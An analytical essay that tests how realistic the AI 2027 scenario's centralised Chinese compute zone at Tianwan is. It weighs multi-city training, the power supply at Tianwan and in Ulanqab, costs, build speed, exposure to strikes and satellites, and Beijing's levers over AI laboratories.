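Distance alone rules out tensor parallelism between cities. Light needs about 10 milliseconds to cross 2,000 km of fibre. A 100-layer model that had to exchange data once per layer, in both the forward and backward passes, would spend about two seconds waiting on every small batch of text.

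### How much data has to travel

With data parallelism, the amount of data sent between sites matters far more than a delay of 10 milliseconds. A model with a trillion parameters and two bytes per gradient produces 2 terabytes of data per exchange. Sending that over one 800-gigabit-per-second channel takes 20 seconds. If the computation in each step also takes 20 seconds and the chips sit idle during the exchange, training takes twice as long.

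One fibre can carry many channels at once, each on a different wavelength of light. With 40 channels, the exchange takes half a second and lengthens the step by 2.5%. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by sending the gradients of some layers while the chips are still working on others. The amount sent doesn't depend on the number of chips at each site, because each site adds up its own gradients first. With more than two sites, each may have to send up to twice as much.

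The government wants backbone links of this kind between its computing hubs, running at 400 and 800 gigabits a second. Pengcheng Laboratory plans a direct optical line of about 1,000 km between Shenzhen and Guizhou, using fibre with four light paths instead of one, according to HK01's *China's First All-Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster Enters Use* (2026). But a training run would need much of such a line to itself, and the planners intend it to serve many users.

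Engineers can also exchange gradients less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, even the single channel adds only 20 seconds to the 2,000 seconds those steps take, or 1%. But the copies of the model then diverge between exchanges. Suppose the text at one site pushes a parameter up and the text at the other pushes it down. If the sites exchange at every step, the two changes cancel out. After 100 separate steps, each copy has built many further changes on its own version, and the average of the two may be a worse model than a single run would have produced. Measurements of speed don't reveal this loss, so researchers have to train the same model both ways and compare the results.

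Shah and Blier (2026), in *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, propose a compromise in which small, changing groups of sites exchange results. They also propose having the network copy and add up data in transit. They work for the foundation behind DoubleZero, a long-distance network, so they have an incentive to favor training over long distances, yet they still call training in one place the "gold standard".

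### Three kinds of work

Pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, is the hardest work to split across sites. All the chips update the same parameters, so everything above about exchanges applies.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which a site can do alone with its own copy of the model. The site sends back text and occasionally fetches new weights. A million attempts of 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) each come to about 400 gigabytes, which takes four seconds to send on one 800-gigabit channel. New weights for the trillion-parameter model are another 2 terabytes. In AI 2027, OpenBrain updates Agent-2 once a day, and sending 2 terabytes a day to a site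 would take an average of 0.2 gigabits a second. However, distant sites work with a slightly outdated model, so their attempts are less useful for correcting the current one. The chips that update the weights also still have to exchange gradients.

*AI 2027* describes a similar division of work. In its scenario for March 2027, three of OpenBrain's datacentres generate training data and two others update the weights.

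Serving users is the easiest work to spread across distant sites. Each site has a complete copy of the model and needs nothing from the others, though it helps to be near the customers. Research experiments are also fairly easy to spread, because most are small enough to run on one cluster. A national project could therefore spread much of its work across sites with little loss of performance. Only the biggest pretraining runs, and the part of reinforcement learning that changes the weights, give it a technical reason to put chips in one place.

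### What companies have tried

American developers already train models across multiple sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, although neither company has published the distances between its sites. These examples would be much weaker evidence against the need for a single site if the buildings were on neighbouring plots rather than in different cities. The paper also cites an analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could train over much greater distances using "dark fibre", unused cables already in the ground.

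Chinese companies have published distances, but for smaller runs. China Telecom trained a model with 177 billion parameters on 1,024 chips over 500 km of installed fibre, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. A full set of two-byte gradients for that model would be 354 gigabytes and take 3.5 seconds to send over one 800-gigabit-per-second channel. *GeoPipe* (2025) used 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three datacentres. Zhou and colleagues mention a run by Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom that combined different chips over 1,500 km, and complain that the industry announces a lot but discloses few details.

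*GeoPipe* reports building a dedicated optical network that loses no data and has a predictable delay. Such a network is useful because chips inside a cluster usually communicate by a method that lets one machine write directly into another's memory, and the common version of that method does not naturally extend over long distances, according to *ScaleAcross* (2026). *CrossPipe* (2025) tries to reduce the slowdown from distance by changing the order in which chips compute and send data. Its motivation is that cloud customers often can't get a large block of chips in one region.

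These experiments show that training across cities works. But 1,024 chips are about 0.05% of the 2 million H100-equivalents in the fictional zone of February 2027, and a method that works on 1,024 chips can still fail on a hundred times as many.

### The 2,000-kilometre test

In an essay translated by Ginger River Review, Liu Yunjie makes the much bolder claim that tests of training across 2,000 km reached 98% of the efficiency of a single site. He had given the same figure in December 2025, adding that it held for equal amounts of compute, according to Jin Feng (2025) in Science and Technology Daily.

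The figure probably comes from the white paper by Zhou and colleagues, which Liu's institute published in August 2025. They used a version of the open model Mixtral enlarged to 101 billion parameters, and 24 Nvidia H20 chips in two clusters. The clusters were named after Qingyang in Gansu and Hangzhou near the coast, with more than 2,000 km of fibre between them. The researchers cut a single copy of the model into six blocks of layers, gave each block four chips, and divided the blocks between the clusters.

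| Run | Text sequences per step | Seconds per step | Speed relative to one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 30 | 60.7 | 100% |
| Two sites | 30 | 68.4 | 89% |
| Two sites, sending while computing | 30 | 64.4 | 94% |
| Two sites, other traffic on the line | 30 | 171.1 | 35% |
| Two sites, other traffic, reserved path | 30 | 70.2 | 86% |
| One site, larger batch | 128 | 210.4 | 100% |
| Two sites, larger batch | 128 | 214.8 | 98% |

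The 94% is slightly too high because the single-site run used for comparison did not send data while computing. The 98% comes from a fairer pair of runs. Using more text in each step makes the chips spend longer computing, so delays on the line take up a smaller share of the time. This is a reasonable choice because real training runs also use large batches.

However, the two sites shared a single copy of the model, so they never had to exchange and average a full set of gradients. The fibre carried the output of one block of layers to the next. If the model kept Mixtral's usual width, that was about 4 gigabytes in each direction per step in the smaller runs, whereas a full set of gradients would have been 202 gigabytes. In another run, the engineers cut the bandwidth between two clusters to 0.4 gigabits a second, and training still ran at a third of its normal speed. At that bandwidth, a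 full exchange of gradients would have taken over an hour.

Splitting a model this way should not reduce its quality, because the sites share one copy and there are no separate copies to drift apart. A larger project could run many pipelines in parallel, with each site averaging the gradients of its own layers. But by Zhou and colleagues' formula, the bandwidth needed between sites grows with the number of pipelines. A frontier run might process a hundred times as much text per step with a model several times as wide, and would then send roughly the 2 TB in the earlier example. Zhou and colleagues also ran two pipelines at once on 32 chips, but they report only that it worked and give no efficiency figure.

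Using the H20, a chip Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, also helped. Faster chips would finish their computing sooner, so the same network delay would take up a larger share of the total time.

Or Liu may have had a later test in mind. He told Science and Technology Daily that a model on the scale of 100 billion parameters took about 16 seconds per step on his institute's network and needed more than 500,000 steps, but the shortest step time in the white paper is 54.5 seconds. At the speed of the 98% run, 500,000 steps would take 3.4 years, so the run on those 24 chips can only have been a demonstration.

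The test is better evidence that reserving part of a line helps. Other traffic cut training to 35% of its single-site speed, and a reserved path brought it back to 86%. Liu's team showed something similar in December 2025 with astronomical data. An ordinary connection fell from 42 gigabits a second to less than one when other traffic arrived, while a reserved one stayed at 50. Even at 50 gigabits a second, sending 2 TB would take more than five minutes, which is slow for the largest models.

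Zhou and colleagues make a more modest case than Liu. They designed their system for companies that want to adapt an existing model on a few dozen rented chips for a few days. They expect developers of general-purpose models to want all their chips in one machine room. If that isn't possible, they expect these developers to move servers to similar rooms in the same city and use no more than three centres. They don't think such a developer would choose distant sites or mixed chips unless forced to.

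### Mixed chips and Huawei's large systems

Chinese laboratories often have to train on a mix of chips. When chips work in lockstep, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones, though engineers can compensate by giving weaker chips fewer layers of the model. *H2*, a paper on training with more than 1,000 chips from several makers, also lists differences in software, in how each maker carries out basic operations and in the programs chips use to communicate. Zhou and colleagues added four Iluvatar CoreX cards to their 24 H20s and spread the work over two sites. With 17% more cards, training was 11% faster than on the single site. That is a decent result, but the test was very small, and Zhou and colleagues thanked Iluvatar, among other companies, for its help.

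Moving different types of chips to Tianwan would not make them more alike, so a planner could just as well leave each type in its own cluster and connect the clusters. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which clusters with different chips train a model together asynchronously. Such methods reduce waiting time but bring back the risk that the clusters' copies of the model diverge.

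Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, shown in Shanghai in July 2026, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips so closely that they work like one computer, which makes up for the weakness of the individual chips. In Asia Society's account, Alvin Wang Graylin calls this an expensive but viable way to train faster. Practitioners told him that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, and one rated them below the H100. Even if each Ascend 950 equalled an H100, the zone of February 2027 would need 244 SuperPoDs. The zone would therefore be a network of separate machines even on a single site, and spreading it over several cities would mean replacing some short cables with long ones.

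Chinese engineers can fit a large system into one building. The 100,000-card Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou takes up 2,000 square metres and contains more than 1,600 km of cable, according to its chief designer, Li Bin, in Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026). Keeping it running for months is a separate problem. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst interviewed for Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware* (2026), counts long-term stability among the main engineering challenges, along with fast connections, storage and cooling.

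Stability matters because one broken chip can stop a whole run. If every chip failed once in five years on average, a run on 100,000 chips would lose one about every 26 minutes. Engineers save their progress regularly and keep spare chips ready, but the interruptions add up. Only long runs on thousands of Ascend 950s will show how reliable they are. Putting all the chips at one site doesn't make them break less often, but it does make it easier for technicians to swap parts between machines. With several sites that exchange results only occasionally, the others can carry on when one stops, but there are more long cables that can fail.

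Software may be the better argument for training at a single site. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories already spend a lot of engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips, and training across cities would give the same engineers more work. But a single cluster of the usual size is slow. A China Telecom manager told Chinese state television that a new cluster of 10,000 domestic cards in Guangdong could train a trillion-parameter model in about half a year, down from a year. Five such clusters would need about five weeks if connecting them caused no loss of efficiency, and connecting them would still be worthwhile if the loss were considerable.

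For now, Chinese laboratories mostly avoid this problem. Graylin found that they still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. Neither a site at Tianwan nor a fast data line from Guizhou would bring those chips together.

### A few large sites

AI 2027 assumes that training can be split between sites. OpenBrain's campuses are joined by fibre links that cost billions of dollars and let them work almost as if they were next door to each other. After the theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain's security staff close most outside connections but keep the links between the datacentres involved in training, because slowing those links would delay progress too much. The Chinese companies also split tasks between their campuses in late 2026. If that works, they have no technical need to move to Tianwan the following year.

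The scenario assumes that splitting compute among many small clusters is a real handicap, and on this point the arithmetic supports it. Five campuses with 400,000 H100-equivalents each would need only a few very good network lines. Matching them would take about 450 average Chinese AI centres, each with its own line, staff and faults, and each would have to send and receive terabytes for every full exchange.

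Separate ownership also makes it harder to coordinate training across sites. Zhou and colleagues describe how a job that needs chips in two companies' centres can get its share in one, then leave those chips idle while it waits in the other's queue. Their software starts the job in both centres at once and can displace lower-priority work. In the 2,000-kilometre test, it took chips from another job in Qingyang before training could begin. A national project would benefit from that power over other owners' chips, but it could use the power across many sites at once.

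Security aside, a single site saves money on cables, simplifies the software and lets engineers divide a model however they like. Splitting a run across a few large campuses linked by dedicated fibre might slow training by a few percent and add several months of engineering. That estimate rests mostly on arithmetic, because nobody has published a run on hundreds of thousands of chips across Chinese cities. A planner who could choose freely would probably still prefer one site for the largest pretraining run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* predicts that developers will spread their runs over more sites anyway, because enough power is so hard to get in one place.

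## Electricity and location at Tianwan and in Inner Mongolia

Tianwan has plenty of electricity in one place, which is what datacentre developers find hardest to get. The nuclear plant stands on the Yellow Sea, about 30 km east of the centre of Lianyungang in Jiangsu province. Once its last reactor is running, a quarter of its output would cover the 2 gigawatts that the fictional zone draws in February 2027. But many of the companies building China's largest datacentres have chosen Ulanqab instead, about 900 km to the north-west, where wind power is cheap.

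### The plant and its customers

Kokotajlo and colleagues call Tianwan the largest nuclear power plant in the world, but it wasn't in mid-2026, when the zone is founded in their story. It then had six working reactors with a combined capacity of 6.6 GW. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan has 8.2 GW, and two other Chinese plants, Hongyanhe and Fuqing, have 6.7 GW each, according to World Nuclear News' *Tianwan moves step closer to becoming world's biggest nuclear power plant* (2026). The seventh reactor has since raised Tianwan's capacity to 7.9 GW, making it the second largest. The eighth, due in 2027, will bring it to about 9.1 GW and make it the largest.

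Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's lead is mainly nominal, since most of its reactors have stood idle since the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Antena 3's *Ce mai mare centrală nucleară din lume a mai pornit un reactor*, a Romanian report based on the South China Morning Post, also quotes David Fishman of the energy consultancy The Lantau Group. He says it is unusual in China to put eight reactors on one site, which takes a very large piece of suitable land, and he expects Tianwan to remain the country's biggest nuclear complex. A planner who wanted as much nuclear power as possible on one site would therefore choose Tianwan.

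The finished Tianwan plant should generate more than 70 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned* (2026). A constant load of 2 gigawatts (GW) would use 17.5 billion kWh a year, about a quarter of that output. The 4 GW that the zone draws in August 2027 would use about half if sustained for a year.

Factories and households already use Tianwan's electricity, and China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) describes the seventh reactor as a new source of steady power for the East China grid. CNNC owns half of the plant's operating company, China Power Investment Corporation owns 30%, and Jiangsu Guoxin Group, a provincial state company, owns the remaining 20%. Beijing could give orders to these owners more easily than to Alibaba, but it would have to find other power for Tianwan's current users or leave Jiangsu with less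 electricity.

A planner could avoid this by promising the zone the output of the two newest reactors and leaving the customers of the older six alone. Each new reactor delivers about 1.1 GW after the plant's own needs, so together they slightly exceed the zone's first 2 GW. But in the scenario, the zone has its power capacity in place by mid-2026. The seventh reactor joined the grid only on 8 October 2026, and the eighth may not be ready by February 2027, so at Tianwan that power could only have come from existing customers.

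CNNC is also building a second nuclear plant, Xuwei, about 8 km from Tianwan. Its first phase will have three reactors with a combined 3.1 GW. They should generate 11.5 billion kWh a year, about two-thirds of what a 2 GW site would use.

### What a direct line would require

A datacentre that buys its power from the grid gains little from being beside a nuclear plant, because a site with equally strong power lines elsewhere in Jiangsu would do as well. The location matters more if the operators run their own cables from the reactors. They might then avoid grid fees, and the zone's power supply would stay inside its perimeter.

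Two gigawatts is nearly the whole output of two reactors, and every reactor stops for weeks at a time to refuel. A datacentre that depended on two reactors would lose half its power whenever one stopped, so engineers would have to connect it to at least three reactors or keep a large grid connection in reserve. They would also need substations to handle the load and batteries to cover the moments when supply switches from one source to another.

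The Chinese projects that have drawn attention for supplying power directly to datacentres use wind and solar. In May 2026 Datang International, a state-owned power company, opened a 500-megawatt solar plant at a cloud computing hub in Ningxia. Zhao, Fan and Han write in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* that investors saw it as the country's first large project to supply green power directly. Datang's shares rose by more than 130% in a month, and the company issued eight warnings about the risks of buying them. The investors' excitement suggests that direct supply was not routine.

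In Inner Mongolia, wind and solar farms feed a computing cluster over a dedicated line that bypasses the public grid. The first phase has a capacity of 360 megawatts and can deliver more than 700 million kWh a year, according to a state television report relayed by Global Times. The developer expected to finish another 500 megawatts by the end of 2026.

A 2 GW zone would need 25 times as much electricity as that first phase delivers. Supplying it the same way would take about 9 GW of turbines and panels, and the site would still run short on calm nights. Tianwan's reactors produce the same amount of power in any weather. But the grid they supply depends on them, so sending a quarter of their output elsewhere would be a much bigger decision than connecting a new wind farm. A General Secretary who had just made the zone a national priority could presumably get the permits, but he would have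 more trouble replacing the electricity taken from the grid.

### How much compute 2 gigawatts can run

AI 2027 assumes the zone needs 1 kilowatt for each of its 2 million H100-equivalents, which includes some allowance for less efficient chips. But two Chinese sites that use Huawei chips appear to need about twice as much per H100-equivalent.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a site in Ulanqab run by the datacentre company VNET has 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For a Huawei site near Hohhot, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI bases these estimates partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, so they could be off by a fair amount. But the two per-H100-equivalent figures are much closer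 to each other than to the scenario's figure.

| | In AI 2027 | At the two sites' rates |
|---|---|---|
| Power for 2 million H100-equivalents (February 2027) | 2 GW | 3.6 to 4.2 GW |
| Power for 5 million H100-equivalents (August 2027) | 4 GW | 9.0 to 10.5 GW |
| H100-equivalents that 2 GW can run | 2 million | About 1 million |

At these rates, the zone would use about half of Tianwan's output in February 2027. In August 2027, it would need more than the roughly 8 GW that the finished plant generates on average.

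The scenario's zone also contains smuggled Nvidia systems, which use less power for the same work and supply about 30% of the compute that China adds in the year to mid-2026. Even if those systems used no electricity, the other 70% of the zone's chips would need 2.5 GW at VNET's rate. Newer Huawei chips may be more efficient. But the scenario counts a Huawei 910C as only 0.4 of an H100, and if Epoch AI rates the chip more highly, a zone full of them would need even more power than the table shows.

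So 2 GW is realistic for a very large site, but probably too little for the amount of compute that AI 2027 puts at Tianwan. Tianwan could still supply the zone's first stage. To reach 5 million H100-equivalents on Huawei chips like these, the zone would also need a great deal of power from the grid, which would weaken the case for building next to the nuclear plant.

### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, which used to call itself China's potato capital, now wants to be the capital of tokens. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) explains that companies go there for cheaper land, cheaper electricity and a cooler climate. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and cooling them takes less power in a cold place. Water may be more of a problem. When Xi visited in October, he told managers to coordinate computing with the supply of electricity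 and water.

Ulanqab has 89 datacentre projects, according to Lianhe Zaobao, including some by Chinese companies such as Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, and one by Apple. Electricity use is a better guide than the number of projects to how much is running. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that the city's data services used 4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, up 85% on a year earlier. That is an average of about 920 megawatts. All the city's datacentres together, including those that do no AI work, were therefore drawing less than half of the 2 GW that the zone draws in February 2027. If their consumption grew by another 85%, they would average 1.7 GW in the first half of 2027, close to the zone's draw.

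The newest campuses are far from their full size. On 6 August 2026 the green technology company Envision opened its Galaxy Campus, which includes a 120,000-square-metre building that Envision (2026) calls the world's largest single building for AI. Envision also says the campus can grow to more than 2 GW. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* puts the campus at 800 MW, of which Envision delivered the first 120 MW within a year. That is 6% of the 2 GW that would make Galaxy comparable to the Tianwan zone.

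| Site | Power for computing in 2026 | Planned or projected |
|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Huawei, near Hohhot | 170 MW | 351 MW in the first quarter of 2028 |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | 120 MW delivered | 800 MW, or more than 2 GW |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | None yet | 1 GW, partly open by the end of 2027 |

Envision wants the building to hold up to a million AI chips at full size, with a combined 1,000 EFLOPS. If the company counts at 16-bit precision, that equals about a million H100s, half of what the zone has in February 2027. Two gigawatts would give each chip about 2 kilowatts, close to the power per chip at the two sites with Huawei chips.

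DeepSeek's project is perhaps the most relevant to the scenario, because DeepSeek is one of the firms most like DeepCent. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* relays a Bloomberg report, attributed to people familiar with the plans, that the company wants to build a 1 GW campus in Ulanqab. DeepSeek has not announced the project, and the cost, chip supplier and construction schedule are unclear. If the report is right, a leading Chinese laboratory is planning its own computing site in 2026, far from Tianwan.

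The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* describes another round of deals in August for planned projects. In May, the datacentre parks of Hohhot and Ulanqab together had 273 EFLOPS of AI compute, according to China Daily. By the usual rough conversion, that is about 14% of what the zone holds in February 2027.

Ulanqab shows that companies will gather in one place without being ordered to and without merging. The city has encouraged them with a three-year plan to provide computing for training and running AI models nationwide. Each company has its own building, chips and customers, but they share the wind, the power lines and the fibre out of town.

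If the government did want to pool compute, the campuses in Ulanqab might be useful because they are close enough to connect with short fibre lines. The state could combine several companies' chips for one training run without moving any servers. That would be faster and much cheaper than building at Tianwan. The hard part would be getting Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance to agree, but they would be just as reluctant to send their chips to Jiangsu.

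### The price of power and the price of chips

Datacentres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kWh, all charges included, and those in the Yangtze delta around Shanghai pay 0.76 to 0.80. These prices come from Zhang Jianxue, who manages a China Mobile computing centre in Inner Mongolia and has an interest in making the region look cheap.

| 2 GW running all year | Price per kWh | Annual bill |
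|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 0.33 yuan | 5.8 billion yuan |
| Yangtze delta | 0.76 to 0.80 yuan | 13.3 to 14.0 billion yuan |
| Difference | 0.43 to 0.47 yuan | 7.5 to 8.2 billion yuan |

The difference in electricity cost is about $1.1 to $1.2 billion a year. That is a lot for a company whose rivals pay the lower price, and it explains why so many have moved north. But it is small compared with the cost of the site. Epoch AI's estimates for both Huawei-based sites imply about $38 billion of investment per gigawatt, most of it presumably for chips and servers. At that rate, a 2 GW site would cost $76 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, it loses about $15 billion in value each year, and the more expensive electricity adds only 7 or 8% to that.

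Electricity at Tianwan might cost less than Zhang's prices for the delta suggest, because those are what customers pay through the grid, and a contract with the plant could be cheaper. Nye writes in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* that China's state-owned nuclear developers benefit from cheap capital and long-term contracts for their power. If the zone paid 0.50 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the extra cost compared with Inner Mongolia would fall to 3 billion yuan a year. But long-term contracts mean that other buyers may already have a claim on the electricity, and the plant's owners would give up revenue on every kilowatt-hour sold to the zone for less than the grid pays.

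Chips are the bigger expense by far. To reach the scenario's full 2 million H100-equivalents at the costs Epoch AI estimates for these sites, China would have to spend $137 to $158 billion, or roughly 1 trillion yuan. That is about half of what Beijing reportedly plans to spend on the whole national computing network over five years. The project would need the money within months, and enough chips would have to exist to meet the target.

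Equipment worth $76 billion loses about as much value in a month of standing idle as the zone would save on electricity in a year by moving to Inner Mongolia. A government in a hurry should therefore choose whichever site can open first.

### How fast China builds

In AI 2027, the zone goes from almost no chips in mid-2026 to 2 GW in February 2027, about eight months later, and then doubles in another six months. Envision took a year to deliver its first 120 MW. VNET's site is growing faster, and Epoch AI expects it to add about 480 MW between the autumn of 2026 and the third quarter of 2027. If one project can do that, four teams of similar size working next to each other might build 2 GW in about a year, provided they had enough transformers and cooling equipment.

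Across the whole of Ulanqab, the average power draw of data services rose by about 420 megawatts in a year, even though dozens of companies were building there at once. The zone would have to grow roughly seven times as fast. However, the companies in Ulanqab may have been waiting for chips more than for builders, and the zone in the story gets over 80% of the country's new chips.

Reactors take much longer to build. Construction of Tianwan's seventh unit began in May 2021, and the unit entered commercial operation five and a half years later, in December 2026. Global Times' *China’s Tianwan Nuclear Power Plant Unit 7 completes nuclear fuel loading* (2026) reported that engineers loaded the fuel in August, so even the last steps took months. Nobody could build a nuclear plant for the zone within the scenario's timetable, so putting the zone next to an existing plant was the right choice.

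The substations, power lines and buildings would still have to be built. For these to be ready in mid-2026, work would have to have started well before the General Secretary changed his mind, and in the scenario it did not. A determined government that gave the order in mid-2026 might have had 2 GW of working datacentre capacity at Tianwan in late 2027 or 2028. That would be very fast for a project of this size, but too late for most of the events in the scenario.

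### A target on the coast

By August 2027 in the scenario, the Pentagon is planning physical attacks on Chinese datacentres. Tianwan would be awkward to defend because submarines and ships in the Yellow Sea could fire at it from close range, and their missiles would cross very little Chinese territory. Ulanqab is several hundred kilometres inland. Long-range missiles can reach it too, but China would have more time to detect them and more chances to shoot them down. Such threats once led Chinese planners to build factories deep in the interior, in a campaign known as the Third Front.

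The reactors might offer some protection from attack. An American president would hesitate to order strikes next to eight of them, since an accident could spread radioactive material over Jiangsu and perhaps across the sea to South Korea, an American ally. But attackers could stop the zone from computing without hitting a reactor, by striking the substation that feeds the datacentre. Even that would carry some risk, because reactors need a reliable power supply to run their cooling pumps after they shut down.

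An accident at either site could also affect the other. A leak at the plant could force China's best AI researchers to leave their guarded housing, and a fault in the plant's design could stop several reactors at once. Six of the plant's eight reactors are Russian designs, and the Russian state company Rosatom has supplied the first fuel for the two newest. Fishman thinks China chose Russian reactors more for its strategic relationship with Moscow than for technical or commercial reasons. The plant's reliance on a foreign supplier, even a friendly one, makes it an odd location for a site whose main purpose is secrecy.

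If security is the reason for the zone, these risks count against Tianwan in particular, because planners could build the same fence around an inland site and supply it from the grid.

### What satellites can see

Nobody could hide a 2 GW datacentre at Tianwan from satellites. Its buildings would cover a large area, and the substations, cooling equipment and construction would be visible for a year or more before it opened. Epoch AI can already estimate the power of much smaller Chinese sites from satellite images.

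Epoch AI's entry for VNET's campus in Ulanqab gives the power to the nearest megawatt but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. Epoch AI also has to estimate which chips they are, partly from what was available to buy. Pictures of roofs and fans can't show whether a building contains Huawei's best chips or its older ones, or whether the people using them work for one company or for a national project.

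The number of chips running in a datacentre might be somewhat harder to estimate on the coast than in the desert. Tianwan's eight reactors will give off about 15 GW of waste heat, presumably most of it into the sea. A 2 GW datacentre cooled with seawater would need fewer of the rooftop fans that analysts count, and it would add only about an eighth to the plant's waste heat. American analysts would still see the buildings, but they could badly misjudge how many chips were running inside.

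Foreign governments would find it even harder to detect a merger that involved no new building. If the companies in Ulanqab began to train a joint model, the city would look the same from above, and its electricity use might not change much, because the chips would be just as busy as before. Foreign governments would need intercepted messages or people inside the companies to find out.

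## Whether the state can merge laboratories and move researchers

In AI 2027, one order from the General Secretary begins to bring China's best researchers together under DeepCent and eventually into guarded housing at Tianwan. The real government has many ways to make AI companies do what it wants, most of them much milder than this. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a takeover is less likely as a result, because Beijing can already steer the companies and has little need to seize them.

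### Advice, vetting and chip permits

The state's mildest method is advice. In March 2025, officials reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, for fear of leaks and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. They did not forbid the trips, but Chinese technology companies have good reason to take such advice seriously. In the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, Didi had to leave the New York Stock Exchange and pay about $1.2 billion, though Didi, Ant and Alibaba all remained separate companies.

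Companies also need government approval before they can offer a generative AI service. They have to pass a review for safety problems and possible abuse, as Huang and Li describe in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*. Baidu, for example, showed its Ernie chatbot to invited users in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until the end of August. In the summer of 2026, officials discussed a stricter review that could force a laboratory to delay a model's release or keep foreigners from using it. The Commerce Ministry had also raised the idea of limiting who may fund AI start-ups, according to Reuters sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*. These reviews let officials hold back a finished model, but don't give them control over what researchers work on or with whom.

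Control over chips comes closer to what the zone would require. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would soon be allowed to buy Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why. According to Asianet Newsable's *China Could Reportedly Let BABA, ByteDance, DeepSeek Buy NVDA H200 Chips*, the companies could use the chips only for training, and only on public data. Officials were considering approving fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than half of what the companies had requested.

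An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the whole batch would equal a tenth of the zone's computing power in February 2027. The permits show that Beijing can already decide which companies get certain scarce chips and what they do with them. But Beijing planned to divide the chips among at least three rivals, when it could easily have chosen one. Analysts cited in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, thought Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

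### The state's stake in DeepSeek

A state investor can gain influence over a company for very little money. In April 2021, a company owned by several state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. Such holdings, often called golden shares, give officials a say in a company's decisions, but ByteDance still competes with Alibaba and Tencent in AI.

DeepSeek gave the state less than that. In May 2026 the national AI investment fund looked set to lead the company's first outside funding round, of up to $4 billion, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). When the round closed in June, the fund had put in only about 980 million of the roughly 51 billion yuan raised, or 2%, as Zheng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's Second Funding Round Closes*.

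Most investors had to pay into a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, where they have no votes and cannot withdraw for five years. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the state fund was the one exception and invested directly, keeping its voting rights. Liang's voting control is therefore not quite complete, but the fund's stake can't be much more than 0.3%, because DeepSeek was worth more than $50 billion by then.

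DeepSeek's second funding round, in October 2026, raised 105.5 billion yuan. The investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. United Daily News' *Details of DeepSeek's Second Funding Round* reports that state-linked investors supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each put in 8 billion yuan. Since investors in the round received about 17% of DeepSeek in total, the state-linked ones got a little under 5%.

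They got no votes either. IT Home's *DeepSeek Closes New Round, Liang Wenfeng Keeps Absolute Control* estimates that Liang still holds about 67% of the company, directly and indirectly. World Journal's *DeepSeek's Second Round Adds 31 Shareholders* reports that some state investors did not invest because they did not want to join his partnership, and that those who did join receive little information. Liang's terms were almost non-negotiable, and investors wanted more shares than he was offering.

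Perhaps Beijing didn't try to take control. If it ever does, these investments could help. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* confirms from registration records that DeepSeek's new backers include China Mobile and China Telecom. Both companies run large datacentres. SMIC, which makes advanced chips for Huawei, reportedly invested too. If Beijing wanted DeepSeek to lead a national project, it could start by asking these companies to serve DeepSeek first.

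The national AI fund is too small to buy DeepSeek at the 615.5 billion yuan investors valued it at in October, which is about ten times the fund's entire capital. The state would have to find the money elsewhere or force Liang and his investors to accept much less. Some of those investors are state-owned, so the state would bear part of the loss itself.

### Limits on travel

The March 2025 advice became much firmer in 2026. In May Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that selected AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad (carried by the Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Nuclear scientists and managers of state companies have faced such rules for years, but applying them to private firms was unusual. Officials also chose people for their individual importance, regardless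 of rank or employer.

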